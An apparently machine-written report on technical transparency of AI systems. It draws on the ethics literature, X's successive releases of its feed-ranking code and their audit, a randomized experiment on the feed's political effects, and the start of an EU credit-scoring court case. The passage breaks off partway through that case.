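# Technical transparency of AI systems: whom it serves and whether it can be achieved

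## What technical transparency means and the claims made about it

Technical transparency is access to the inside of an artificial intelligence (AI) system: its code, the data its developers trained it on, its settings, its weights, or the computation that turns an input into an output. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the system performs well. They determine the output in most current AI systems, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote. A company can give this access to everyone by posting files online, or to a few parties, such as an auditor or a court.

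Most writing on AI ethics includes calls for some kind of transparency. Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, cite a count of 84 sets of ethical guidelines in which transparency was the most common principle. They connect the word's appeal with the everyday metaphor of knowing as seeing. Light and clarity stand for understanding, while darkness and the "black box" stand for the lack of it. "Transparency" therefore sounds good even when no one has specified who will look at what, and why.

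### Publishing, inspecting, checking and understanding

Writers use "transparency" for at least four different things. Publication means making part of a system available to outsiders. Inspectability means that someone can examine that part, and it does not require publication, since an auditor can examine the part under a duty of secrecy. Checking means settling a definite question, such as whether a program uses an applicant's postcode or contains a security flaw. Intelligibility means that a given person can understand how the system works well enough for a given purpose, such as predicting its output or contesting a decision.

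Code can be public and its purpose well understood without anyone checking it properly. In 2011 a flaw, later named Heartbleed, entered OpenSSL, a program on which hundreds of thousands of web servers relied for security. In *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, the technology scholar danah boyd (2016) points out that all the source code was public, that everyone agreed what the program ought to do, and that many businesses had strong reasons to want it free of faults. Two and a half years still passed before anyone checked the relevant lines well enough to find the flaw. The example is weaker evidence about AI than boyd suggests, because a programmer who looks at the faulty lines of OpenSSL can recognise the mistake, while a faulty weight in an AI model looks like any other weight.

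People can also check a system without inspecting its internals. Someone with black-box access can only give the system inputs and see its outputs, but they can still submit pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the answers. White-box access adds the weights and the internal computation. The philosopher Paul de Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, accepts that outsiders can audit closed algorithms from their inputs and outputs, but considers this laborious and the results limited.

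Some philosophers define transparency relative to an audience and its purpose, since people differ in what they can understand and what they need to know. In *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022) call something transparent when relevant and understandable information about it is available and accessible to an audience, and is sufficient for that audience's purpose. Each condition can fail while the others hold. For example, a civil-society group might ask for a model that predicts reoffending so that it can test the model's fairness. If the owner refuses, the information is available, in that it exists, but not accessible. If the owner releases it in a footnote that no search engine finds, it is barely accessible. By understanding, Hayes and colleagues mean grasping how pieces of information are connected. Someone who knows that a model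 favours homeowners only because an engineer said so may not understand how it comes to favour them. Hayes and colleagues also allow two standards of understandability: an objective one, met if an expert could grasp the connections, and a subjective one, met if the particular recipient could.

Under this definition, technical transparency supplies only the "available and accessible" half. A file of weights may be all a bank's engineer needs to find out why error rates rose last month, but the same file may be useless to an applicant who wants to know how to get a loan. The definition also separates transparency from openness, which Hayes and colleagues treat as an attitude of people and organisations. Edward Snowden's leaks, for example, brought some transparency to the US National Security Agency's surveillance tools, although the agency was in no way open. Standards writers have taken up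 the idea of fitting transparency to its audience. Mihály Héder of the Hungarian research institute SZTAKI explains that draft standard P7001 from the IEEE, an engineers' association, distinguishes between users, bystanders and experts, and divides the experts further into groups such as auditors and accident investigators.

People also disagree about which facts transparency should cover. Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial intelligence and the value of transparency*, distinguishes outward from functional transparency. Outward transparency, which requires only honesty, concerns a system's relations with the world around it: why its developers built it, how honestly they and the press describe its abilities, and whether the people who deal with it know it is a machine. Walmsley mentions the airline Aer Lingus, which let a chatbot handle customers' first messages on Twitter and disclosed this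 only if someone asked.

Functional transparency concerns a system's inner workings, and Walmsley distinguishes between understanding how the system works in general and understanding why it produced a particular output. COMPAS, a commercial program that several US states have used in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole, computes a risk score from the answers to 137 questions. A prisoner may ask how the program generally weighs answers about housing against answers about education, or why it gave him a score of 80%. Anyone who has the general formula and the prisoner's answers can work out his score. But an analyst could also explain that score without knowing the whole formula, by pointing to a handful of extreme answers. Technical transparency belongs on the functional side of Walmsley's distinction, but functional transparency requires having an explanation, while technical transparency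 provides only access to the material for one.

### A network of nine numbers

A very small network makes the gap between inspecting and understanding concrete. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which is either 0 or 1, and three units that do arithmetic on them:

- Unit A is on (has the value 1) if x1 + x2 exceeds 0.5.
- Unit B is on if x1 + x2 exceeds 1.5.
- The output is 1 if A − B exceeds 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

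Each unit has two weights and a threshold. These are 1, 1 and 0.5 for A; 1, 1 and 1.5 for B; and 1, −1 and 0.5 for the output. Those nine numbers define the entire network, and anyone can see them. The reader still has to work out what the network does, most easily by trying every input.

| x1 | x2 | A | B | A − B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
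| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The network outputs 1 when exactly one input is on. Unit A turns on when at least one input is on, unit B turns on when both are, and the network subtracts B from A. The exactly-one rule comes from how the network's nine numbers combine, and no single number represents it. A reader also can't tell which numbers matter by looking at them. Raising A's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 doesn't change the output, but raising B's from 1.5 to 2.5 keeps B off, so the network outputs 1 whenever at least one input is on.

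A reader who has worked this out still does not know what the inputs represent. The same nine numbers could control a lamp with two switches, or flag a benefit claimant who appears in one official register but not in another. The meaning of the inputs depends on how somebody uses the network, which the reader cannot learn from the weights.

A person can't understand a model with billions of numbers by reading each one and working through every case. At one number a second, reading a billion would take about 32 years. SBS's *City-Sized Minds* (2026), an article for general readers, illustrates the scale with a model of 200 billion numbers, which in 14-point print would fill about 46 square miles of paper, enough to cover San Francisco. The table of cases is a worse problem. Two on/off inputs give four rows, 30 give about a billion, and 300 give more rows than there are atoms in the observable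 universe. Nobody can try every combination of inputs, so the reader needs something like the short rule "exactly one input is on", and has to find it in the weights without a complete table to check it against.

That becomes hard long before a network has billions of weights. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks from their structure, released a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes three of them, all trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the smallest, which has ten weights and handles lists of two, the researchers could deduce from the weights alone that it would err about once in 13,000 tries, very close to the error rate they measured. They thought they more or less understood the next, which has 32 weights. The third has 432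 weights, handles lists of ten and is right 95.3% of the time, but they could not fully explain it despite substantial effort. They worked out what five of its 16 internal units compute (one holds, roughly, the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent), but most of the other eleven have too many connections for the same approach to work.

ARC's test is strict. An explanation counts as full only if the network's accuracy can be deduced from it and it leaves no more coincidences unexplained than training would account for. Someone who only wanted to know whether the network ever ignores the last item on the list could accept a far less complete explanation. But the researchers also had complete white-box access and a precise statement of the task the network was trained to do, which most people trying to understand a deployed system lack.

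### Why people cannot see in, and why seeing may not help

The sociologist Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity in systems such as spam filters, card-fraud detectors and credit scores. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or state. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people lack the training to read code. The third arises from machine learning itself, from the form of its algorithms and the scale at which they operate. The nine-number network could be opaque in either of the first two ways, if its owner kept it secret or its reader didn't know what a threshold was. The third form appears only with something like ARC's 432 numbers. The distinction matters for policy because the remedies differ. Disclosure ends secrecy, and training or a competent interpreter makes up for illiteracy, but neither helps much with a computation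 that even trained people cannot follow.

Whether people could ever understand such a computation is a separate question. Hayes and colleagues discuss how two philosophers define opacity. Paul Humphreys calls a process *essentially* opaque to someone if that person, by nature, could never know all its relevant elements. Claus Beisbart replies that what is relevant depends on the aim of the inquiry, and he prefers to call a thing opaque to the extent that it is difficult to know and understand. Hayes and colleagues mostly side with Beisbart. On that view, opacity comes in degrees, and better tools can reduce it.

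The best-known argument that seeing a system is not the same as understanding it comes from a 2018 article by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford. They describe the usual reasoning as the belief that people who are shown a mechanism will understand how it works, and that this understanding gives them control because they can then hold someone to account. Either step can fail. Hayes and colleagues quote the article's statement that "[s]eeing inside a system does not necessarily mean understanding its behaviour or origins". People learn how a complicated system behaves largely by interacting with it, and an observer of a system that keeps changing sees only its state on one day. Ananny and Crawford therefore propose, in Larsson and Heintz's summary, looking across a system instead of into it, so as to include the people and institutions connected to the software.

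The nine-number network is a small counterexample, since a person can understand it by looking inside and working for a minute. Looking inside is also the quickest way to answer some questions about larger systems, such as whether a formula contains a term for age. Ananny and Crawford show that seeing inside a system does not guarantee understanding it. Evidence is needed to determine how often it leads to understanding, and for whom.

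### Three claims

Three claims about technical transparency recur in this literature:

- Experts gain more from it than laypeople do.
- Most AI systems in use cannot be made technically transparent.
- Being able to inspect a system falls short of understanding it.

In this report, an expert is someone trained to analyze AI systems, such as an engineer, auditor or researcher. A layperson is someone without that training who uses an AI system or is affected by its decisions.

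De Laat defends the claim about experts. He starts from the position that everyone should see everything, but after weighing the objections he reserves full transparency for oversight bodies, while individuals receive an explanation of the decisions that affect them. His reasons are mostly about harm, since public datasets would leak private information and public models would invite cheating. A separate argument is that laypeople would understand little of what they saw. *Explainability as a means for transparency?* offers some support for this, based on focus groups with 26 lay users of several apps. What these users wanted to know depended on their experience with the app and its subject, and on how serious an error would be. They also cared about background information that technical explanations leave out. A study of this size can show that lay users ask for different things than experts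 do, but not what they would gain from seeing inside a system.

Writers cite five obstacles to support the claim that most systems cannot be made transparent. The most familiar is complexity. A single decision tree is easy to follow, but de Laat describes how developers seeking accuracy moved to methods that train hundreds of trees and take a vote, so that no one tree accounts for the result. Second, outsiders may lack the data they need to understand an algorithm. An outsider would learn nothing from Facebook's News Feed algorithm without the data, boyd argues, because it ranks each person's posts by comparison with everybody else's behaviour, and releasing the data would violate those people's privacy. Third, developers update many models as new data arrive, so an interpretation that held last month may no longer hold. Fourth, owners invoke trade secrecy, even for systems used in tax collection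 and border control, because public agencies buy so much of their software. Fifth, people being assessed may game a system once they know how it works. Walmsley gives the example of job applicants who put "Oxford" or "Cambridge" into a CV in invisible white text to get past a screening program.

Only some of these obstacles support the claim that access "cannot" be given. Trade secrets and gaming are reasons for an owner to refuse access or for a legislature to restrict it, but the owner could still grant it. Complexity does not block access either, since an owner can copy a file of billions of weights like any other file. It limits what the recipient can do with the file, so it belongs with the claim about understanding. Missing parts and constant change do limit access itself, though only to a degree.

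The claim about inspection is true but not very interesting if it means only that looking at a system is different from understanding it. It is more informative when it specifies the reader, the purpose and the system. For example, ARC's researchers fell short of understanding a system of 432 numbers by their own strict test, while a patient schoolchild could understand one of nine.

Many systems are simple enough for people to understand. De Laat thinks sites that rank hotels and restaurants from customers' reviews can safely publish their formulas, which are little more than weighted sums, because a hotel owner who learns that cleanliness counts will clean the rooms. Walmsley observes that older programs made of hand-written rules are transparent by design, so outsiders can't learn how they work only when an institution chooses to keep the rules from them. Some researchers would extend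 this transparency to machine learning by using only models simple enough for a person to follow. Where that is impossible, Walmsley suggests relying on contestability, the ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it reviewed.

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll goes further in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018) and argues that no system is wholly inscrutable. People build software for a purpose, and whoever deploys it has judged it fit for that purpose. Outsiders can demand the reasons for that judgment, the design documents and the test results, and they can study the system's inputs, outputs and effects. If an advertising company cannot explain why someone saw a particular advertisement, Kroll attributes this to a design choice, since the company finds the resources to build a system that attracts clicks. He calls it malpractice for developers to apply machine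 learning to data without asking what the result should capture.

Kroll grants that the mechanisms of learned systems are generally hard to understand, and that mathematical limits make even some ordinary programs impossible to examine fully unless their designers plan for it. His argument succeeds by changing what people should try to understand, from the mechanism to the goals, assumptions and evidence behind it. That may well be enough for a regulator. Someone refused a loan, however, wants to understand that one decision. Kroll expects that a legal right to an explanation would not help them do so, and would draw attention away from unfairness to whole groups.

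## X's published feed-ranking code, 2023 to 2026

X, called Twitter until July 2023, is the only major social network to have published parts of the program that chooses what its users see. Its default feed, "For You", mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts from other accounts. The company has published code for this feed several times since March 2023, leaving out different things each time. Readers of the code have included academics and people who wanted a larger audience for their posts.

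At the core of the feed is a weighted sum. For each candidate post, a model predicts the probability that this particular viewer will like it, reply to it, report it and so on. The program multiplies each probability by a ranking weight, a number that X's staff choose, and adds up the results:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + … + w(report) × P(report)

X's code scores a post by adding up the predicted probabilities of user actions, each multiplied by a ranking weight. The weight for reporting a post is negative. To recompute a score, an outsider needs the code that does the sum, the ranking weights, the trained model that supplies the probabilities, and the data that goes into the model. Most of the confusion about X's releases comes from mixing up these four components.

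### The releases

Twitter put the first version on the code-sharing site GitHub on 31 March 2023. Elon Musk, who had bought the company five months earlier, said that anyone interested would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". The repository's list of components includes services that fetch posts, models that group users by interest, filters for rule-breaking content, and a neural network called the heavy ranker, which makes the predictions. Twitter did not release the trained models or their data. Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, called the release highly redacted and incomplete, but saw no sign that the published parts were inauthentic. Harsher critics complained that nobody could understand the code without the missing data, as Robison (2023) reported in *Elon Musk’s open-source Twitter code is ‘completely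 dishonest’ and akin to misinformation*.

Twitter published its ranking weights in 2023, in the introductory file (README) of a companion repository, but accounts differ on how much a reply was worth. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with. That makes a reply worth 27 likes, or 13.5 retweets. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* puts it at 27 retweets. Both may be right. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* reports that Twitter revised the file soon after publishing it, and Landian News lists the revised weights, so the value of a reply probably fell from 27 to 13.5, though someone may have confused likes with retweets.

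After another update in July 2023, X barely changed the public repository for two years, although Musk had said the real algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours. In September 2025, X added 65,319 lines at once. The new code brought Grok, the language model of Musk's company xAI, into the system that labels, filters and ranks posts. It named 30 ranking weights but no longer gave their real values.

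On 20 January 2026 X published a rewritten system in a separate repository. *X's algorithm source code drops* (PPC Land, 2026) reported that Musk had promised to release all the code that recommends posts and advertisements, with updates every four weeks. X adapted the new ranker, Phoenix, from an early version of Grok. Phoenix is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. X left out the ranking weights "for security reasons", and also left out the trained model and the training data.

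The next large update came on 15 May. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) describes a program that runs every step from fetching posts to ranking them. X included a small model to run it with, but *X just open-sourced its algorithm* (2026) notes that this was a two-layer "toy" and that the production weights were still missing, so outsiders could now run a feed ranker but not the one X used. The repository's history showed only two recorded changes by then, too few for a four-week schedule unless X had combined several updates into one.

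In July Musk promised to publish X's entire code once a security review was complete. According to The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026), X would also invite outsiders to verify that the public code matched what ran on its servers. The release of 13 August 2026 was a large step toward publishing the full code. It included the working ranking weights and the code that filters posts, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like", 2026). Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, quoting TechCrunch, puts the codebase at 10 to 15 times its previous size. X also began to introduce a tool that lets users check whether it has put labels on their account or posts that might limit their reach.

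### Auditing 615,000 lines

Most published analyses of the code covered only parts of it. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, examined whether an outsider could use the code to audit the system. They studied the 2025 version, partly because they had begun before the January repository appeared and partly because X's help pages still referred to the older code. Such audits are rare; in a review they cite of 176 studies of algorithms, only one study, of news apps, had inspected source code.

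The repository holds about 615,000 lines, which would take far too long to read in order, and it lacks the weights, thresholds and instructions to Grok that X withheld. Bekavac and Mayer therefore used what they call a backwards walk. They started from the code that assembles the finished timeline and followed each decision back to the component that supplied its input, then to that component's inputs, and so on. They stopped when they reached either published code that explained the decision or something missing from the release, which they call a dead-end. They used X's announcements only to choose which components to look for, and checked every finding in the code, using language models to help trace references between files.

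Before classifying a component, Bekavac and Mayer checked that the feed could reach it. X had rebuilt the feed in 2025 around a single main pipeline but left three unused pipelines from 2023 in the repository. Those old files refer to 36 settings that no longer exist anywhere in the 2025 code, including 17 ranking weights, filters against posts from "competitor" accounts, and a rule that exempted verified authors from a condition on reaching strangers' feeds. All 36 appear, with names and default values, in the July 2023 version. Without the reachability check, an auditor would have reported these leftovers as things X was hiding, and Bekavac and Mayer admit they would have too.

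They then sorted the components that the feed does reach into four tiers of inspectability:

| Tier | What an outsider can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The logic and the values it uses | The formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale of 0 to 100 |
| Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values X runs it with | The factor that lowers the score of strangers' posts, 0.75 unless X overrides it |
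| Interface only | That the program calls a component, and what comes back | The component that attaches Grok's labels to a post |
| Opaque | A name | The internal table of "evergreen" posts, which gain extra routes into feeds |

The reputation formula shows that even disclosure in the best tier can explain little. It starts from PageRank, a measure of an account's importance computed from who follows whom. If r is the raw PageRank, the reputation is 130 + 5.21 × ln(r), rounded and kept between 0 and 100. Anyone can apply this formula with a calculator. But in the 2025 feed, reputation is only one input to a ranking model that X did not publish, so the formula does not show how much reputation matters.

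### One reply on its way to a feed

Bekavac and Mayer illustrate the tiers with a reply by a user who pays for X's blue checkmark. The reply is a candidate for the feed of a viewer who does not follow that user.

1. A service that merges about 35 sources of strangers' posts fetches the reply. The code shows the merging, but settings outside it determine which sources run and how much each contributes.
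2. The program drops the reply if it is more than 48 hours old, a duplicate, or something the viewer has already seen. These rules are fully inspectable.
3. Other services attach information: the author's paid status, a score for how well the post matches the viewer's interests and, if X has switched this on, Grok's labels. Outsiders see only that the information arrives.
4. A model called Navi, also outside the release, predicts 15 kinds of engagement. The program computes the weighted sum with weights that X keeps elsewhere. It then multiplies the result by 0.75 because the author is a stranger and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 of the score.
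5. If X has switched them on, four filters remove the reply if Grok has labelled it as gore, adult content, spam or violence. The filters are easy to read. How Grok decides what counts as spam is nowhere in the code.
6. The program combines the surviving posts with advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow, in positions fixed in the code. One of these modules, a video carousel, depends on a product that is missing from the release.

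An auditor can therefore work out that, by default, the reply keeps 56.25% of its score, but cannot say what that score was.

The clearest omission from the published code is the values of the ranking weights. All 30 default to 0.0, and X replaces them with real values while the system runs. Otherwise every post would score zero and there would be no ranking. The permitted ranges reveal little about the real values. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, by ernests, reproduces the lines that define the weight for a reply that the post's author engages with, which was 75 in 2023. The code allows any value from −10,000 to 10,000, so it does not establish whether such a reply raises or lowers a post's score.

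Bekavac and Mayer count 13 dead-ends. Two are the ranking models, Navi and the then inactive Phoenix. Three concern Grok's labels: how Grok produces them, how X defines them, and which topics its topic scores refer to. Two concern evergreen content, where the release lacks whatever fills the table of posts and a separate index of videos. The other six are the interest-matching scores, the data behind the reputation score, the real ranking weights, the switches that turn parts of the system on, the source of verification marks other than the paid blue one, and the video product. Some of the missing pieces are the ones that matter most for a feed, so readers of the code could not tell whether paying for a checkmark raises a post's score or how many legitimate posts the spam label removes.

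The audit was still useful to people who knew what to look for. One of Grok's labels gives a post's political leaning as left, right or neutral. A comment in the code describes the label as for metrics only, and Bekavac and Mayer found no published filter or ranking step that uses it. They also found a setting that lets X log how many posts with each label the system has shown each viewer. The code does not show whether the setting is on or who uses the logs, but a regulator now knows to ask about it.

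### What the August 2026 release settled

X's August release clearly resolves one of the 13 dead-ends by making the ranking weights public again, though for the new system and not the one Bekavac and Mayer audited. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a programmer's walk-through of the August code, counts about sixty predicted actions, each with its own weight. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying a link 20 and a report −234. A reply to an original post has a weight of 20 if the viewer and the post's author follow each other.

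Two more gaps have been partly filled. Outsiders can now see which kinds of engagement Phoenix predicts, and Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch that they can run the ranker themselves. That does not establish that the weights they would run are the ones behind X's live feed, and May's toy model is a reason to check. The configuration also shows whether many switches are on or off by default. One of them, which is off, would choose posts by little-known authors by taking calculated risks on them.

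Navi, another of the 13, matters less now that Phoenix does the ranking. Bekavac and Mayer did not examine the new repository, so there is no comparable check for the remaining nine. Some of the missing pieces may have been published, and others may no longer exist in the rewritten system.

The parts included in the August code are often quite readable. If several posts by one author are competing for a place in the feed, the first keeps its full score, and the next three keep 62.5%, 43.75% and about 34%. Each step halves the distance to a floor of 25%. The program also uses a single factor of 0.75 for strangers' posts and for replies and reposts from followed accounts, so the auditors' sample reply would apparently now keep 75% of its score instead of 56.25%. Before showing a post, the system applies 26 more checks if the viewer does not follow the author. These checks bear directly on complaints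 about "shadowbanning", the suspicion that X hides people's posts without telling them. A post can reach an author's followers normally and never appear to anyone else, because X tolerates more false alarms from its spam detection when recommending a stranger's post.

All of this assumes that X runs the code it has published. Bekavac and Mayer point out that outsiders generally cannot confirm this, and several Slashdot commenters raised the same doubt within days of the August release. The outside verification that X announced in July would address that doubt for the version the reviewers examined. X changes the system often, so they would have to repeat the work.

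### From written rules to a learned ranker

In 2023 the code boosted users who paid for the blue checkmark, multiplying their scores by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for viewers who did not. Someone who knew a little programming could find that rule, understand it and object to it. The 2025 feed no longer has the rule, and paid status is now an input to the ranking model, where it may raise a score, lower it, or raise it for some viewers and lower it for others. In *X just open sourced its algorithm*, helloai also found no bonus for paying users in the newer repository's scoring code, but noted that Phoenix might have learned to favour them anyway.

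A neural network's published code describes its arithmetic, which is the same whatever the network has learned. In the nine-number network in the previous section, raising one threshold changed the rule the network followed but not the instructions for adding and comparing. To find out whether Phoenix favours paying users, someone would have to run the trained model on many posts, switch the author's paid status on and off, and compare the scores. Reading the code helps with this test of inputs and outputs only by showing that paid status is one of the inputs.

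Two researchers made a similar point to Engadget about the January release. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, who simulates social networks, said that the earlier system calculated a score from the numbers of likes, shares and replies, whereas the new one relies on Grok's estimate of how likely a user is to like or share the post. This exaggerates the change. The heavy ranker of 2023 was already a neural network, and its weights multiplied probabilities, as the list of weights in Social Media Today shows. The bigger difference is that X has removed many of the hand-written rules and hand-picked signals around the network. TechCrunch's *X open sources its algorithm while facing a transparency fine* quotes X's description of the new system as having no "manual feature engineering for content relevance".

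John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thinks this hides decisions even from X's own engineers. They have the model's weights and the data, so they can run experiments that outsiders can't, and they still choose the sixty or so ranking weights by hand. But if a user asks why the feed showed one post above another, the engineers often can't find the reason in a line of code either. Thickstun also worries that such releases only look like transparency. He told Engadget that they give the impression that someone could use the code for auditing or oversight, when "that's not really possible at all". Bekavac and Mayer's audit of an older, more rule-based version did produce specific questions for a regulator, which suggests he is slightly too pessimistic.

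The system generates each of Grok's labels once and stores it. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so an auditor who ran Grok again on the same post might get a different label. Even if X published Grok's instructions and weights, nobody could reconstruct a past decision exactly without the stored labels.

### What users made of the code

Each major release prompted a lot of advice on how to get more views. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*, a blog post, reproduces a widely shared summary from 2023 that said a like gave a post a 30-fold boost, a retweet 20-fold and a reply none, and concluded that likes and retweets mattered much more than replies. The README's weights rank these actions in the opposite order. The repository contains both a light ranker, which pre-sorts posts for the search index, and a heavy ranker, which makes the later and more important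 choice, so it is easy to take numbers from the wrong one. The blog post also quotes the correct claim that the code treated "author_is_elon" as a special case. According to helloai, this special case was in the telemetry, which collects statistics.

In January 2026 a post with more than 350,000 views told users that X would reward those who "raise the vibrations of X". Others recommended posting video or sticking to one subject. Thickstun said that nobody could draw such conclusions from what X had released. He was clearly right, because neither the ranking weights nor the trained model was available.

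The August release is a better test because this time it included the weights. That day, Malk wrote in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* that "one report can destroy your entire post". Others divided the weight on reports, 234, by the weight on likes, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. This is wrong because the weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will report or like a post, not the number of reports it has already received. Suppose the model gives a viewer a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. The possible like adds 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 to the score, and the possible report subtracts 234 × 0.0001 = 0.0234, less than half as much. The weight on reports has to be large because reports are so rare. A mass-reporting campaign does not subtract 234 points per report, though it could still hurt a post in other ways, such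 as by triggering moderation or changing what the model learns.

Antipov's headline, that copying a link is worth 40 times a like, could lead readers to the same mistake. X has since added a long comment to the code explaining the point about reports, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains it clearly enough for someone who has never programmed. So the information reached the public in usable form, but only after somebody had interpreted it. The viral posts are also a biased sample of lay readers, since bold and simple claims spread best. Nobody seems to have tested how many ordinary users understood the feed correctly.

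Users could draw some simple, sound conclusions from the code. The Knight First Amendment Institute observed in 2023 that because negative feedback carried a large weight, people could improve their feeds by marking posts they disliked as "not interested". X's label-checking tool requires even less interpretation. Users who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file that shows whether X applied labels to their account or posts in that time. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes X's aim that people should be able to "answer for themselves whether a platform is limiting their reach". The file is much closer than 300,000 lines of code to what users worried about being hidden want to know, although a label alone does not explain why X applied it.

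### An experiment that did not need the code

None of the releases could have shown whether X's feed changes people's political views, even if they had been complete, because the answer depends on what people post, what they click on and how they react to what they read. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) reports a randomized experiment that answered the question for one country and one summer. The researchers needed no cooperation from X, because X let its users choose between the algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed.

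The polling company YouGov recruited active users of X in the United States, 76% of whom were already using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks between July and September 2023. At the end, 4,965 people completed a second survey. Some also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they saw under each setting, so the researchers could compare the two feeds' content.

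Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one gave slightly more conservative answers than those who stayed. The difference was 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who started with it on. Neither change had a detectable effect on which party people supported or how warmly they felt towards each side.

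The recorded feeds suggest why the effects were lopsided. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts by traditional media. People exposed to it began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after it was turned off, so their chronological feeds still showed those activists' posts.

Because the experiment assigned users at random, it provides far stronger evidence about the feed's effects than any reading of the code. But the effects come from the smaller group of about 1,200 people who began on the chronological feed, and the margins of error are wide. The shift on the Trump investigations could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 10.2 points. X has also replaced its ranker since 2023. And the experiment can't show which part of the system favoured conservative posts. Bekavac and Mayer suggest that code could help there, by showing whether a tilt could arise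 from the choice of candidate posts, the ranking weights or the treatment of paying users. The two methods complement each other, but the experiment needed no technical transparency to answer the question most members of the public would ask.

### Reasons to publish, reasons to withhold, and the law

Musk argued in 2023 that publishing the code would be "incredibly embarrassing at first" but would then lead to rapid improvement and earn users' trust. X also invites programmers to suggest changes to the code, and Coleman said he would like an algorithm made partly by the public. Outsiders could more plausibly fix a visible mistake in a filter than improve a neural network, which they could hardly do without the data to retrain it.

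The case for withholding information rests on security, preventing manipulation and protecting trade secrets. Bekavac and Mayer accept that full disclosure of moderation rules and safety thresholds would help organized groups evade them, but add that outsiders can't tell whether a particular omission is justified because they can't see what is missing. X, for example, published its ranking weights in 2023, withheld them in January 2026 for security reasons and published them again seven months later. X may have finished a review in the meantime or made the system harder to game, but it is difficult to believe that the weights were ever very dangerous to reveal.

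European law also requires X to disclose some information about how it recommends posts. The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Platforms must give users a plain-language account of the main factors that determine their recommendations. Regulators can demand an explanation of a recommender's design and logic. Vetted researchers can request non-public data that they need to study risks to society, such as effects on elections. The Act doesn't mention source code, but it doesn't rule out requests for it.

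In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act for three breaches, none of which concerned ranking. They involved the blue checkmark, which looks like proof of identity but requires only a subscription, X's public archive of advertisements, and researchers' access to data. X had by then published far more of its recommendation code than any competitor, but this did not make up for the data that researchers were entitled to and could not get.

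Bekavac and Mayer offer their list of dead-ends as a guide to what researchers should request under the Act. For instance, to find out how a paid checkmark affects a post's score, they would ask for the model's scores on matched posts with the author's paid status switched on and off. X could supply those scores without publishing any more code.

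## A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation of a credit score

The Digital Services Act covers online platforms. People in the EU who are refused a loan or a phone contract by an automated system can instead use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the handling of personal data, but lawyers disagreed for years about how much of an explanation it requires. The leading ruling on this question arose from a refused phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

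### CK's score

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a contract to a woman, called CK in the court papers, because of an automated assessment of her creditworthiness by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her.

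*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judgment in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) eventually interpreted the law, recounts that the company told her it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The company also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

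In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR. The ruling became final, but the company sent CK nothing more. When she asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city decided that the company had already done enough. It did so in January 2020, according to the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), the administrative court before which CK challenged the city's decision. That court now had to work out what exactly the company owed her, and it appointed an expert, who listed four things:

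- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula that produced the score;
- the value she received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when a formula treats everyone in their thirties alike.

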